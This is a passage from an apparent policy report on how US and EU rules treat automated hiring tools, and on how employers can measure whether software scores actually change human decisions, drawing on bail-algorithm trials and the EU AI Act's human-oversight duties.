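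Agreement between a manager and the software is weak evidence that the software influenced the manager. Suppose each would pick the best finalist 80% of the time working alone. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both pick the best finalist for 64% of vacancies even if neither sees the other's choice. Under the presumption, all of those decisions would count as influenced if the manager had looked at the score.

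In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the department, on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, to narrow the presumption to the statutory standard. The objection has some force, because the act requires an effect on the outcome and the presumption starts from agreement. But the act expressly permits presumptions, and only the employer has records of what the manager read and when, so an applicant who had to prove influence herself would almost always fail.

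An employer could still improve its position through paperwork alone. Under the lower standard in the August proposal, it could rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output. A manager could type "suitable" beside thirty names in a minute, then open the ranking and follow it. The October draft makes this harder because whether she analysed substantial evidence is a factor. An employer could also delete from its handbook the instruction to follow the score, while managers carry on as before. But rewording documents wouldn't get around the amount of data if the score summarises a year of scanner records that nobody could check by hand.

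### Human review and enforcement in Colorado

Human involvement before a decision can help a Colorado employer rebut the presumption, but the act also provides for human review afterwards. After an adverse outcome, a person can request "meaningful human review", which the employer must offer where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence and not "default to the system output". Under the final rules, a company that refuses a review as commercially unreasonable must support its refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

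The applicant ranked 140th could use this procedure if her diploma was missing from the data. The act lets her correct the record but not the score, because employers don't have to correct "opinions, predictions, scores". To get a different result, she would have to persuade the reviewer.

She also can't sue under the act. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. If he thinks a violation can be corrected, he must usually give the employer 60 days to correct it, unless the employer broke the act knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an additional full-time employee. The department said in the October cover letter, which Crenshaw quotes, that the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations".

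The department adopted its final rules on 19 November 2026, and they may differ in detail from the October draft. xAI has 28 days from adoption to ask the federal court to block the act. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the attorney general cannot enforce the act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion. Employers therefore have a compliance date of 1 January but no firm date for enforcement.

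### California's privacy rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) narrowed its rules under the state's privacy law with each version. In 2023 it proposed to cover any system that facilitates human decisions "in whole or in part", according to National Law Review's *California’s Privacy Regulator Had a Busy November*. Its next cited draft (CPPA, 2024) covered technology that could "substantially facilitate human decisionmaking", meaning that the output was a key factor in the decision. The final version covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions.

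Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes the definition. A business substantially replaces human decisions if it uses the output "to make a decision without human involvement". For human involvement to count, the reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other relevant information; and
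- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

This threshold depends little on the weight of the software's score. If the score contributes 50 points out of 100 and a trained manager analyses everything before deciding, the rules don't cover the tool. If the score contributes 10 points but nobody looks at the total before the rejection goes out, the rules apply. Even a reviewer who agrees with the software every time doesn't bring the tool under the rules, as long as the reviewer did the analysis.

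California's requirements for a human reviewer are close to the ICO's criteria for meaningful involvement, but meeting them has a bigger effect. When a recruiter properly reviews the ranking in the EU, the rest of the GDPR still applies, whereas in California the tool no longer counts as automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), so the employer avoids the duties specific to ADMT. The state's privacy law called for rules on opting out of automated decisions and on access to information about how the tools work.

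The reviewer's training and authority are easy to document. An employer could give recruiters an hour of training, state in its policy that they may depart from the ranking, and add a checkbox marked "I have reviewed all relevant information". The policy would look compliant even if a recruiter kept approving the top thirty applicants without opening or analysing the other 200 files.

It is less clear who would have to prove this. Because human involvement is part of the definition, the CPPA would presumably have to show that it was missing. But National Law Review calls it an exception that companies "rely upon", and companies usually have to prove that they qualify for an exception. Either way, California has no presumption like the one in Colorado's draft, so an employer with well-kept records is in a stronger position there.

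Companies should not be able to avoid the CPPA's rules by calling their algorithms AI. A commenter raised this concern because the CPPA had removed references to AI from the final rules. The CPPA replied that the rules apply to any technology that meets the definition, whatever it is called.

Littler's *California’s Long-Awaited Final Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking* explains that the rules generally apply to businesses with annual revenue above $26.6 million or large volumes of personal data, and exclude non-profit organisations. They cover employment decisions including hiring, pay, promotion, dismissal and the assignment of work. The rules also cover independent contractors, whom Colorado's act probably leaves out.

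Both states' rules apply to automated decisions from 1 January 2027. Mondaq's *Revised Draft Rules For The Colorado ADMT Act And Conversational AI Act* (2026) described Colorado's October standard as closer to California's, apart from differences such as the presumption. The day after Colorado adopted its final rules, Zweifel-Keegan still called the thresholds "vastly different" in *A view from DC* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan's description fits employers better, because if a manager interviews everyone and reads their files, a tool would probably fall outside California's rules but still within Colorado's presumption.

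### Civil rights rules without a weight threshold

California's Civil Rights Council, which writes rules under the state's employment discrimination law, set a much lower threshold. Its rules, in force since October 2025, define an automated-decision system as a computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit or "facilitates human decision making" about one. Employers must keep the related data for four years.

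Using a trained reviewer or giving the tool less weight in the formula doesn't take it outside these rules. The employer's only argument would be that the tool played no part in the decision, for example because recruiters stored the scores but never saw them, and it would then have to explain why it paid for them.

The rules cover software broadly but don't require the employer to justify every use of it. An applicant has to show discrimination, for example that the selection process disadvantaged a protected group, and the employer can defend the process as necessary for the job. Evidence of whether the employer tested the tool for bias is relevant to the claim.

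Illinois's amended Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as hiring, promotion and discharge, and requires them to notify workers when they use AI for these purposes. The statute sets no minimum weight for the software's output, so it still applies if an employer reduces the software's stated share of a score from 40% to 30%.

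### The same hiring process under four sets of rules

The table applies the rules to the warehouse company as if it were recruiting in each place. The Colorado column uses the October draft.

| Arrangement | New York City | Colorado | California privacy rules | California civil rights rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software ranks 230 applicants, and nobody opens the last 200 files | Probably covered | Presumed covered | Covered | Covered |
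| The score counts equally with two interviewers' scores, and a trained manager reviews everything | Outside | Presumed covered | Outside | Covered |
| The score counts for half, and a trained manager analyses everything | Covered | Presumed covered | Outside | Covered |
| The manager ranks finalists herself, then sees a score that agrees | Probably outside | Presumed covered, with good evidence against | Probably outside | Possibly covered |
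| Software shortens interview transcripts without judging anyone | Outside | Outside | Outside | Possibly covered |

In the fourth arrangement, the point at which the manager sees the score has different consequences in New York and Colorado. If she records her conclusion first and the company then lets the score reverse it, New York's third alternative applies. If the company shows her the score before she forms a view, there is no earlier conclusion to overrule, and the company needs no audit unless it relies on the score alone or gives it the most weight. In Colorado, a company that showed her the score first would lose its best evidence of independent judgment. New York's rule therefore gives employers a reason to show managers the score first, which makes it more likely to affect their judgment.

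## How to measure whether an output changed the decision

Most of the American thresholds depend on an employer's formula, policy or records, which the employer can rewrite without changing whom it hires. To find out whether software changed who got the job, someone has to compare the employer's decisions with those its staff would have made without the software.

### Stated weight and actual influence

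An output's stated weight is its share in the formula or policy for a decision, such as 40 points out of 100. Its actual influence is the share of decisions that would have been different if the decision-maker had not seen it. If a recruiter would have decided differently about 12 of 100 applicants without seeing their scores, the scores' influence is 12%.

Once a recruiter has seen an applicant's score, nobody can observe what she would have decided without it. An employer therefore can't determine from its records whether the score changed that decision, and can only estimate the score's influence across a group of applicants.

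The employer also has to define D0. Without the software, the recruiter might read every application or only the first fifty to arrive, and the software's influence will differ depending on which. A sensible choice is whatever the employer would do if the software broke down.

### A ranking of 1,000 applicants

Suppose software ranks 1,000 applicants for one post, and a recruiter reads the top 50 and hires one of them. She chose freely among the 50 and may have passed over the top-ranked applicant, but the ranking alone decided the other 950 rejections.

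The ranking did not change all of these decisions, though. If she would otherwise have read the first 50 applications to arrive, and arrival order is unrelated to the ranking, then on average 2.5 people would be in both groups. The other 47.5 people in the top 50 were read only because of the ranking, and another 47.5 went unread because of it. The ranking therefore changed who was read in 95 of 1,000 cases, or 9.5%. More than 900 of the 950 unread applications would have gone unread either way.

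At the final stage, the ranking can change the outcome for at most two people: the person hired and the person who would have been hired instead. That is 0.2% of applicants, but the ranking may change every hire the employer makes. An employer could accurately quote the first figure to argue that its software is harmless, and a critic could accurately quote the second to argue that it isn't. It is better to report the influence at each stage separately, along with the number of people the software rejected without anyone reading their applications. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns this last group, including those a recruiter would also have rejected, because no person considered them.

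### A score that counts for 30%

The employer then gives each of the 50 a final score, with 30% from the software and 35% from each of two human ratings, so the software has the smallest nominal weight.

How much a rating matters also depends on how widely it varies. Suppose the software's scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 20 points, and each interviewer's ratings have one of 5. If the three ratings are independent, each adds its weight squared times its standard deviation squared to the variance of the final score:

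- Software: 0.30² × 20² = 36
- First interviewer: 0.35² × 5² = 3.0625
- Second interviewer: 0.35² × 5² = 3.0625

The software accounts for 36 of the total of 42.125, or about 85%. Interviewers who give almost everybody between 65 and 75 hardly separate the candidates, so most of the separation comes from the software. If the employer rescaled the three ratings to the same spread before weighting them, the software's share would fall to about 27%.

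A tool can also have a large weight but account for little of the variance. If the software has a weight of 60% and a standard deviation of 2, and two interviewers each have a weight of 20% and a standard deviation of 10, the software accounts for only 15% of the variance. New York City's test of the heaviest criterion would cover this tool but not the one that accounts for 85%.

Statisticians have found this problem in league tables. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, 2013) compared stated weights with measured importance in five composite indices, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings, and found that they hardly ever match. Designers often cannot give components the importance they want by changing the weights, because the components are correlated.

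If interviewers look at the software's score before giving their own, their ratings become correlated with it. If each interviewer's ratings had a correlation of 0.5 with the software's scores and 0.25 with each other's, the software's scores alone would predict about 93% of the variance in the final score. Interviewers' ratings may also match the software's scores because both reflect the same strengths in a candidate, so the employer can't attribute the whole 93% to the software's influence.

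An employer can test whether the software changed who got the job by recalculating the final scores of past vacancies without it and counting how often the winner changes. A share of variance shows only what drives the order of the finalists. The recalculation takes an afternoon with a spreadsheet, but it works only if the interviewers gave their ratings before they saw the software's.

### A reviewer who agrees 97% of the time

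Employers can easily count their override rate, the share of the software's recommendations that reviewers reject. Suppose a tool gives the right answer in 90% of yes-or-no cases and a reviewer working alone gives it in 80%. If their errors are independent, both are right in 72% of cases and both are wrong in 2%, so they agree in 74%. If the reviewer overrides only 3% of the tool's recommendations, the two agree in 97% of cases, and the reviewer is probably following the tool.

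A simple model can estimate how often the tool changes her decision. Assume that she either accepts the recommendation without thinking or judges the case independently, and let f be the share she accepts without thinking. She agrees with the tool in 74% of cases when she judges independently and in 97% overall, so f + (1 − f) × 0.74 = 0.97, which makes f about 88%. The tool changes her decision only in the 26% of those cases where she would have disagreed, or 23% of all cases.

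The reviewer and the tool may get the same difficult cases wrong. At the extreme, she gets wrong every case that the tool does, plus another 10% of cases. Even then, without the tool's influence, her decisions would match its output in at most 90% of cases. Agreement of 97% therefore means that the tool changed at least 7% of her decisions, however much their errors overlap.

This calculation requires the reviewer's accuracy when she works alone, which employers seldom know because they never find out how rejected applicants would have done. High agreement is also weaker evidence that she is following the tool when almost everyone is rejected. If the tool and the reviewer each reject 95% of applicants at random, they agree about 90% of the time. Following the tool can also improve her decisions. In the earlier example, her accuracy rises from 80% to about 89% because the tool is more accurate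 than she is.

### Withholding the output at random

An experiment needs fewer assumptions. The software scores every applicant, but the recruiter sees the scores for only a random half. The two halves are alike on average, so if her decisions differ between them by more than chance would explain, seeing the scores caused the difference.

That difference is only a lower bound on influence, because it equals the share of decisions that went from no to yes minus the share that went from yes to no, while influence is the sum of the two. Suppose the recruiter invites 25 of every 100 applicants in both halves, so the difference is zero. The scores may have changed nothing, or they may have led her to invite ten people she would have rejected and reject ten she would have invited, which is an influence of 20%. At these invitation rates, the influence could be anywhere from 0 to 50%.

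*What's the Harm?* (2022), a paper on experiments by online platforms, similarly points out that a product change with no average effect can leave a sizeable group of users worse off. It shows how to calculate the narrowest possible range for the size of that group, using what the experimenters knew about each user beforehand. In hiring, the most useful thing to know beforehand is the software's recommendation, which exists for both halves.

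### The court trials

Researchers have run this experiment in American courts with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a risk score for people who have just been arrested. It uses a person's age and eight or nine facts about their criminal record to predict whether they will miss a court date or be arrested again if released. A second formula turns the score into a recommendation, which the judge can ignore.

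*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge could release people on a signature or require cash bail. Court staff calculated an algorithm's score in every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. The judge always had the police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Among the 1,891 people in the first year's data, the judge granted 705 signature releases without the score and 705 with it.

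Anyone reading those totals would conclude that the score made no difference. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published the counts by recommendation, which give a different picture:

| What the formula recommended | Cash bail when the judge did not see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Release on a signature | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) |
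| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) |

The judge became more lenient when the formula recommended release and stricter when it recommended bail, and the two changes almost cancelled. Agreement with the recommendation rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the true rise is probably between 2 and 10 points. Seeing the recommendation therefore changed at least about one decision in eighteen. The share is 5.6% if seeing the recommendation never drove the judge away from it, and higher if it sometimes did because the judge distrusted the formula.

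*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the trial, confirms the shift. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature release when the court had the score and 58% when it didn't. Yet across all scores, 28% of people were accused of a new crime when the court had the score and 27% when it didn't. The trial also found no effect on missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. The researchers' best guess is that the score separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly, and that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of people.

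An employer should likewise separate whether a tool changes who gets hired from whether it improves the hires, since it can do the first without the second. In Dane County, the lawyers on both sides also received the score, so some of its effect may have come through their arguments. Similarly, a recruiter who has used the software can influence a hiring manager who never opens it.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from the second trial, which took place in four Utah counties. The researchers assigned each defendant permanently to one group, so judges never decided about the same person both with and without the score. The judges worked from files alone, which makes this trial a closer match for CV screening.

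Utah's judges released 18.3% of people without cash bail when they did not have the score and 23.6% when they had it. The formula recommended release in most cases while the judges usually required bail, so nearly all the changes were toward release, and the difference in the average rates reflects them. Even with the score, judges required bail in about 72% of the cases where it recommended release.

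*Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the research on such tools and concludes that they have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. That finding may not carry over to recruitment, because a judge has a file on one person and a legal duty to decide about her, while a recruiter with 1,000 CVs and a ranking may have no practical way to decide without the ranking. The court trials are therefore a poor guide to how much influence to expect in hiring, though they are a good guide to measuring it.

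### Adapting the trial to hiring

The Dane County analysis assumes that showing the judge one person's score does not affect decisions about anyone else. This is reasonable for bail, because a court can release everyone. But applicants for one post compete, so if a high score moves one applicant onto a shortlist of ten, someone else drops off it, possibly someone whose score the recruiter was not shown. An employer should therefore randomise by vacancy, showing the recruiter the whole ranking for some vacancies and none of it for others. It can then compare how many of the software's top ten get interviews in each group.

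The recruiter may also learn which kinds of CVs the software ranks highly and start choosing similar ones when she can't see the ranking. That would narrow the gap between the groups and make the software look less influential than it is.

Such a trial would also need about 1,000 decisions in each group to have a good chance of detecting a shift as large as Dane County's, and more if the decisions within a vacancy resemble one another. The warehouse company hires too few people for this. Its vendor could run the trial across many customers, and would then have evidence about their reliance on its product, which it otherwise has to guess when it classifies the product under the AI Act.

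The same data can show whether the tool improves decisions, even though nobody sees how rejected applicants would have performed. Ben-Michael and colleagues solved the equivalent problem for people held on bail, since nobody saw what they would have done if released. Suppose each half of an employer's trial has 1,000 applicants and 100 hires, and 70 hires do well in the half with scores and 60 in the other. Random assignment means both halves started with about the same number of good applicants. The recruiter hired ten more of them when she had the scores, so she also turned away about ten fewer. In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score made no significant difference to how often the judge was wrong, and that following the formula automatically would have put more people on bail needlessly.

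This works only if the score affects the result solely through the decision. If the manager who later rates the new employee has seen the software's score, her rating may partly repeat it, which would make the tool's predictions look better than they were.

### Recording a judgment first, and planting errors

A smaller employer can have its recruiter write down a decision, then show her the score and let her change it. This records her decision on each applicant before and after she sees the score, so changes in opposite directions no longer cancel. Suppose she reads 200 applications and, after seeing the scores, changes 18 decisions from yes to no and 12 from no to yes. The influence is 30 in 200, or 15%, while the invitation rate falls by only 3 points.

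Some people change their minds just because they look at an application again. The employer can check for this by asking the reviewer to reconsider a random selection of applications without seeing the score. If she changes her decision on 4% of them, about 11 of the 15 percentage points are probably due to the software.

The method probably understates the score's everyday influence, because a recruiter who has just written down her own view is likely to defend it, whereas in normal work she would see the score first. The method also fails if she rushes her first answers, so the employer should check how long she spends on each file and whether those answers vary. It can't measure the effect of a cutoff if she never sees the applications below it. To measure that, the employer has to give her a random sample of those applications without telling her that they fell below it.

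The employer can also insert known errors to see whether the reviewer catches them. It might take 40 past applications from people who clearly met the requirements, attach low scores to them, and mix them with ordinary files. It also needs to see how many of another 40 comparable files the reviewer rejects with no score attached. If she rejects 28 of the files with false scores (70%) and four of those without scores (10%), the false scores raised her error rate by about 60 percentage points.

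A test that deliberately shows reviewers wrong outputs should use old or invented applications, so that no real applicant loses a job because of it. The errors should resemble ones the software makes, such as overlooking a foreign diploma, because a reviewer who catches absurd errors may still miss plausible ones. The test measures only how reviewers respond to wrong outputs. A recruiter who follows correct scores 95% of the time and rejects most wrong ones is using the tool well, although it may influence her decisions heavily.

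### One ranking tool under seven rules

Suppose an employer in each jurisdiction combines the first two examples. Software ranks 1,000 applicants, and a recruiter reads the applications of the top 50. The software's score then counts for 30% and two human ratings for 35% each. A trained manager considers all the material before choosing. The employer has measured how much the software changes its decisions.

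None of the rules sets a threshold for P(D1 ≠ D0), but the measurement could serve as evidence under some of them. The measurement is irrelevant under the EU AI Act, because vendors must classify a tool by its intended purpose.

New York requires the employer to get an audit if either stage is covered, so the top 50 matter only if somebody reads every application. The Colorado row follows the October draft of the rules.

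| Rule | What triggers it | The 950 nobody read about | The 50 people assessed | Would measured influence matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Intended purpose, and profiling | High-risk | High-risk | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No meaningful human part in the decision, or strong reliance on a score | Probably applies | Probably doesn't apply | Yes, as evidence of strong reliance |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | No meaningful human involvement | Applies | Probably doesn't apply | Partly, if it shows that the review was nominal |
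| New York City, Local Law 144 | Sole reliance, the greatest weight, or overruling other conclusions | Probably covered | Outside, on stated weight | Hardly, unless the city reads "weight" as actual weight |
| Colorado, 2026 act | A more than trivial factor that affects the outcome | Presumed covered | Presumed covered where the outcome matches the output | Yes, for either side |
| California privacy rules | No qualified person who analyses the output and can change the decision | Covered | Outside | Hardly, because the test is what the reviewer did |
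| California civil rights rules | Software makes or facilitates the decision | Covered | Covered | Only if the software played no part at all |

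## What the human overseer must be able to do

If a recruiter agrees with the software in 97% of cases, that figure doesn't show whether she understood the scores, had time to read the files, or could have departed from the ranking without asking permission. The AI Act addresses these matters by requiring the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it (Article 14) and the employer to choose suitable overseers and support them (Article 26).

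### How much oversight a system needs

The provider is meant to reduce risks first, through better data, testing and design, and the overseer deals mainly with those that remain. Article 14 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. If a vendor instructs recruiters to consider the whole list but knows that most of them stop at the first page, it should probably design the product with that habit in mind.

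The measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The article sets no scale for this. A tool that ranks applicants for a recruiter who reads every file needs less oversight than one that sends rejections overnight, but the vendor has to judge how much less.

AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, describes three arrangements in its guide to Article 14. A "human in command" decides when to use the system and is responsible for its results. AESIA expects this arrangement in every case. A "human in the loop" approves each action before it takes effect. A "human on the loop" monitors a system that acts on its own, and can reverse the system's actions afterwards.

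For high-risk systems, AESIA usually recommends that a person approve each action, even when there are many, because harm to fundamental rights may be difficult to undo. Its example closest to hiring is a system that proposes grants for families in need, where an official checks each amount against the family's circumstances. The guide came out of a Spanish pilot in which companies tried the Act's requirements under supervision. It isn't binding. AESIA plans to update it because the December 2025 revision predates the amendments to the Act.

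Under Article 14, the provider can build an oversight measure into the product, such as a setting that hides scores until the recruiter has recorded her own view. It can also identify a measure for the employer to carry out, such as having a second person read a sample of rejected applications. The provider chooses the measures in both cases, although the employer knows more about how its recruiters work.

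Under this division, employers must follow the vendor's instructions for use, so a vendor could state in them that a recruiter needs at least three minutes per application. An employer that allowed twenty seconds would then probably be in breach. But vendors may not want to set such a minimum, because it would make their product look slower than a competitor's.

### The five abilities

The provider must enable overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

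The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it for faults. A recruiter with a ranked list needs to know what the score predicts, which documents it came from, and which applicants the software tends to misjudge. A single list rarely reveals a fault. If an update stops the software recognising diplomas from one country, the recruiter still sees a plausible ranking of 230 applicants. Someone has to compare results across vacancies and months to find the fault, and a recruiter can't do that unless the interface gives her the figures.

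The overseer must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. For the recruiter, this means remembering that an applicant may look weak to her because the software ranked him low. This is the hardest of the five abilities to check.

The overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly. Ranks are easy to misread because they don't show how far apart the scores are. The applicants ranked 25th and 45th may be half a point apart, but a shortlist of thirty includes one and excludes the other. AESIA recommends showing what would have changed the result, for example that two more years' experience would have put an applicant on the shortlist.

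The fourth ability is to decide not to use the system in a particular case, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A recruiter must be able to invite the applicant ranked 140th, and to withdraw a rejection that the system has already sent. Some employers ask for a written reason only when a recruiter departs from the ranking, which makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. Asking for a reason either way removes that difference.

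The overseer must be able to halt the system "in a safe state" through a button or similar procedure. For applicants, a safe state should mean that no more rejections go out and recruiters can still open the files. If recruiters can reach the applications only through the ranked list, stopping the tool also stops the hiring, and few would dare to do it. AESIA asks for a way to deactivate the system immediately, and mentions a continuity plan to restore the process the system supported.

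An employer can produce paperwork for all five abilities even if its overseers have none of them. An authority should therefore ask for evidence of what the overseers have done.

| Ability | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | A certificate from a training course | Recruiters can name the applicants the tool misjudges, and have reported faults |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A warning on the log-in screen | Recruiters catch wrong scores in a test |
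| Interpret the output | A help page about the score | Several recruiters explain the same score correctly |
| Disregard, override or reverse | A policy that permits it | The log shows overrides, with reasons, by staff who needed no approval |
| Stop the system | A button described in the manual | A drill in which a recruiter stopped the tool and no further rejections went out |

A log without overrides doesn't prove a breach, but it is a good reason to run the test with wrong scores.

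### Whether a person has to take each decision

McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, a column for The Next Web, describes the Act as requiring a "human in the loop" who can override the system. The Act does require that ability. But "human in the loop" can also mean someone who approves every action, as in AESIA's guide, so a reader could easily conclude that EU law obliges a person to make each hiring decision. Article 14 requires that a person be able to intervene, but not that a person decide about each applicant.

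The legislators wrote such requirements for other uses. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match from a remote biometric identification system, which recognises people at a distance, until two competent people have separately confirmed it. For real-time identification by the police, Article 5 prohibits any decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the system's output. Article 26 has a similar rule for police searches of recorded footage. None of these provisions refers to recruitment.

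Article 26 also suggests that some high-risk systems are allowed to make decisions. It requires employers to inform people when a high-risk system on the Annex III list will "make decisions or assist in making decisions" about them. The legislators would hardly have included "make decisions" if they had meant to forbid it for every use on the list.

The limit on fully automated rejection comes from Article 22 of the GDPR, not from the AI Act, though the two laws have similar aims. The EU's data protection authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, wrote in a joint opinion on the AI Act that qualified human oversight could ensure respect for Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) are more cautious in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. They argue that a decision may still be automated under Article 22 even if the provider and employer have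 met their oversight duties, because the CJEU looked at the whole process in SCHUFA, while the AI Act covers only how the provider and employer design and organise it.

### What the employer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. For the warehouse company, competence includes knowing what a supervisor's job involves as well as how the software works. A data analyst who fully understands the score might still miss that an applicant who ran a ship's stores has done the same work.

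The Act doesn't define support, which could cover time, access to the original applications, and someone at the vendor who answers questions. Employers remain free to organise their own resources, but for the purpose of carrying out the provider's oversight measures. An employer that assigns one recruiter to 2,000 files can argue that staffing is its own affair, but it still has a duty to give support.

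**AI literacy.** According to Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), the general duty on staff training in Article 4 has applied since February 2025, and the weaker wording introduced by the 2026 amendments has applied since 27 July 2026. Osborne Clarke's comparison shows that the amendments also require the Commission to publish practical examples of compliance and the European Artificial Intelligence Board to adopt recommendations with common objectives.

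*AI literacy*, by Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), takes the AI Act's definition of that term to include the skills to deploy AI in an informed, responsible and safe way. Article 4 no longer requires an employer to ensure that each recruiter reaches that standard. Article 26 is stricter for overseers, who must have the necessary competence, so an employer couldn't defend an incompetent overseer by showing that it had offered her a course. Until December 2027, however, the weaker Article 4 is the AI Act's only rule on her competence.

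Employers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Employers, rather than the vendor, must also make sure that the input data they control, such as job descriptions entered into a screening tool, are relevant and sufficiently representative.

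A "serious incident" triggers a stricter duty to report immediately. The Act's definition includes a malfunction that leads to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so a ranking that unlawfully discriminates against women could qualify. The employer would have to report it first to the provider and then to the authority, and the report could help a rejected applicant sue. Employers therefore have a reason not to look for such incidents, which makes it more important that overseers can raise concerns without risking their position.

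Employers must keep the logs that the system generates, if they control them, for at least six months. The Act also requires a period appropriate to the system's purpose, so an employer may need to keep logs for longer, within the limits of data protection law, in case an applicant complains a year later, for example. AESIA recommends recording both the action the system proposed and the one the responsible person took, because calculating an override rate requires both.

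Before using a high-risk system at work, employers must tell the affected workers and their representatives. They must also tell job applicants that they are subject to such a system. A sentence in the application form may be enough, because the notice doesn't have to give the reasons for any result. Those fall under a separate right to an explanation.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a consultant's article for the International Association of Privacy Professionals, reports that employers and other deployers often wrongly believe compliance is the vendor's job. The article draws on one adviser's clients and gives no figures. Its account fits a division of duties in which the vendor chooses the oversight measures and the employer is responsible for the people who carry them out.

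### Why "awareness" is hard to enforce

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, a systematic error in thinking. They found little in the legislative history to explain why the Act names only automation bias. The European Parliament had referred to experiments showing that people may trust AI more than their own judgement, but the final recitals omit that reference.

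Their first objection is that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least that it should not fall on that party alone. The provider must enable awareness of automation bias, but psychologists trace this bias to many causes, including tiredness, workload, training, task difficulty and whether people have to answer for the outcome. The employer controls most of these. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, and may conclude that a warning is enough.

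Laux and Ruschemeier reject that conclusion because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a warning that changes nothing doesn't make it so. They also read Article 26 together with Article 14, so that the employer's duty to provide competent and supported overseers includes making them aware of the bias. They call this reading plausible, but no court has confirmed it. On a narrow reading, the awareness clause binds only the vendor, so an employer could give recruiters 14 seconds per file without breaching it.

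Laux and Ruschemeier also think awareness is difficult to prove because it is an inner state. Courts do establish inner states, such as intent in criminal law, but a single bad decision is rarely enough to show automation bias, and repeating a company's hiring process as an experiment after a complaint would be slow and expensive. They therefore expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the training materials and decision time stamps for signs of inattention.

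Experts also need to know what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a provider that promises its tool will select every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the tool selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which misses the provider's target. The employer's reviewer may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such ratios. Selecting one more woman would have removed the gap, so a reviewer who let the result stand may have exercised good judgement.

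This objection is strongest where reasonable people disagree about the right answer, and weaker for errors of fact, such as a score that ignores a licence stated in the CV. AESIA suggests that vendors build in a "forced error" mode, which employers would use before launch and in training to test whether reviewers catch planted errors. A few hours of such testing would cost much less than reconstructing a disputed process later. But reviewers may be more alert when they know they are being tested, so passing shows that they can catch errors, not that they usually do.

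Laux and Ruschemeier warn that a stricter duty could also lead providers to encourage reviewers to doubt every result as a way to prove compliance. Reviewers who overcorrect would reject good recommendations, and some of the harm would fall on applicants. Reviewers might also develop algorithm aversion, which is distrust of software even when it is more accurate than people.

Article 14 doesn't apply to exempt pattern-detecting tools, even though a manager may follow their flags too readily. Laux and Ruschemeier propose requiring vendors to consider automation bias before they claim an exemption.

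For high-risk tools, they want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. This would extend the duty to other biases and let it change with the evidence. The relevant draft is prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight, which AESIA said in December 2025 was still under development. Providers that follow an official harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, so the standard's wording could matter more in practice than the article's.

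### Oversight as a means to fairness

Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether anyone can enforce the duty, while Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) argue in *Better together?* that human oversight can serve fairness in three ways. Overseers can correct bias, which protects applicants from discrimination. They can answer for the result, which software can't do because it has no legal personality. They can also bring empathy, by noticing circumstances that the system doesn't account for. In one example, a system penalises an employee who misses deadlines after a bereavement, while a manager who knows about her loss might give her more time.

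Empathy and equal treatment can conflict. A manager may sympathise more readily with an employee who resembles her or who feels able to talk about his problems. The warehouse company could reduce this risk by deciding in advance which circumstances justify an exception and asking every employee about them. A manager would still have to judge individual cases, but getting an exception wouldn't depend on whether she happened to know about an employee's life.

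Corrêa and colleagues conclude that the Act supports these aims only partly, for four reasons:

- The provider chooses the oversight measures without knowing the workplace, and the Act doesn't require it to consult the employer before first use.
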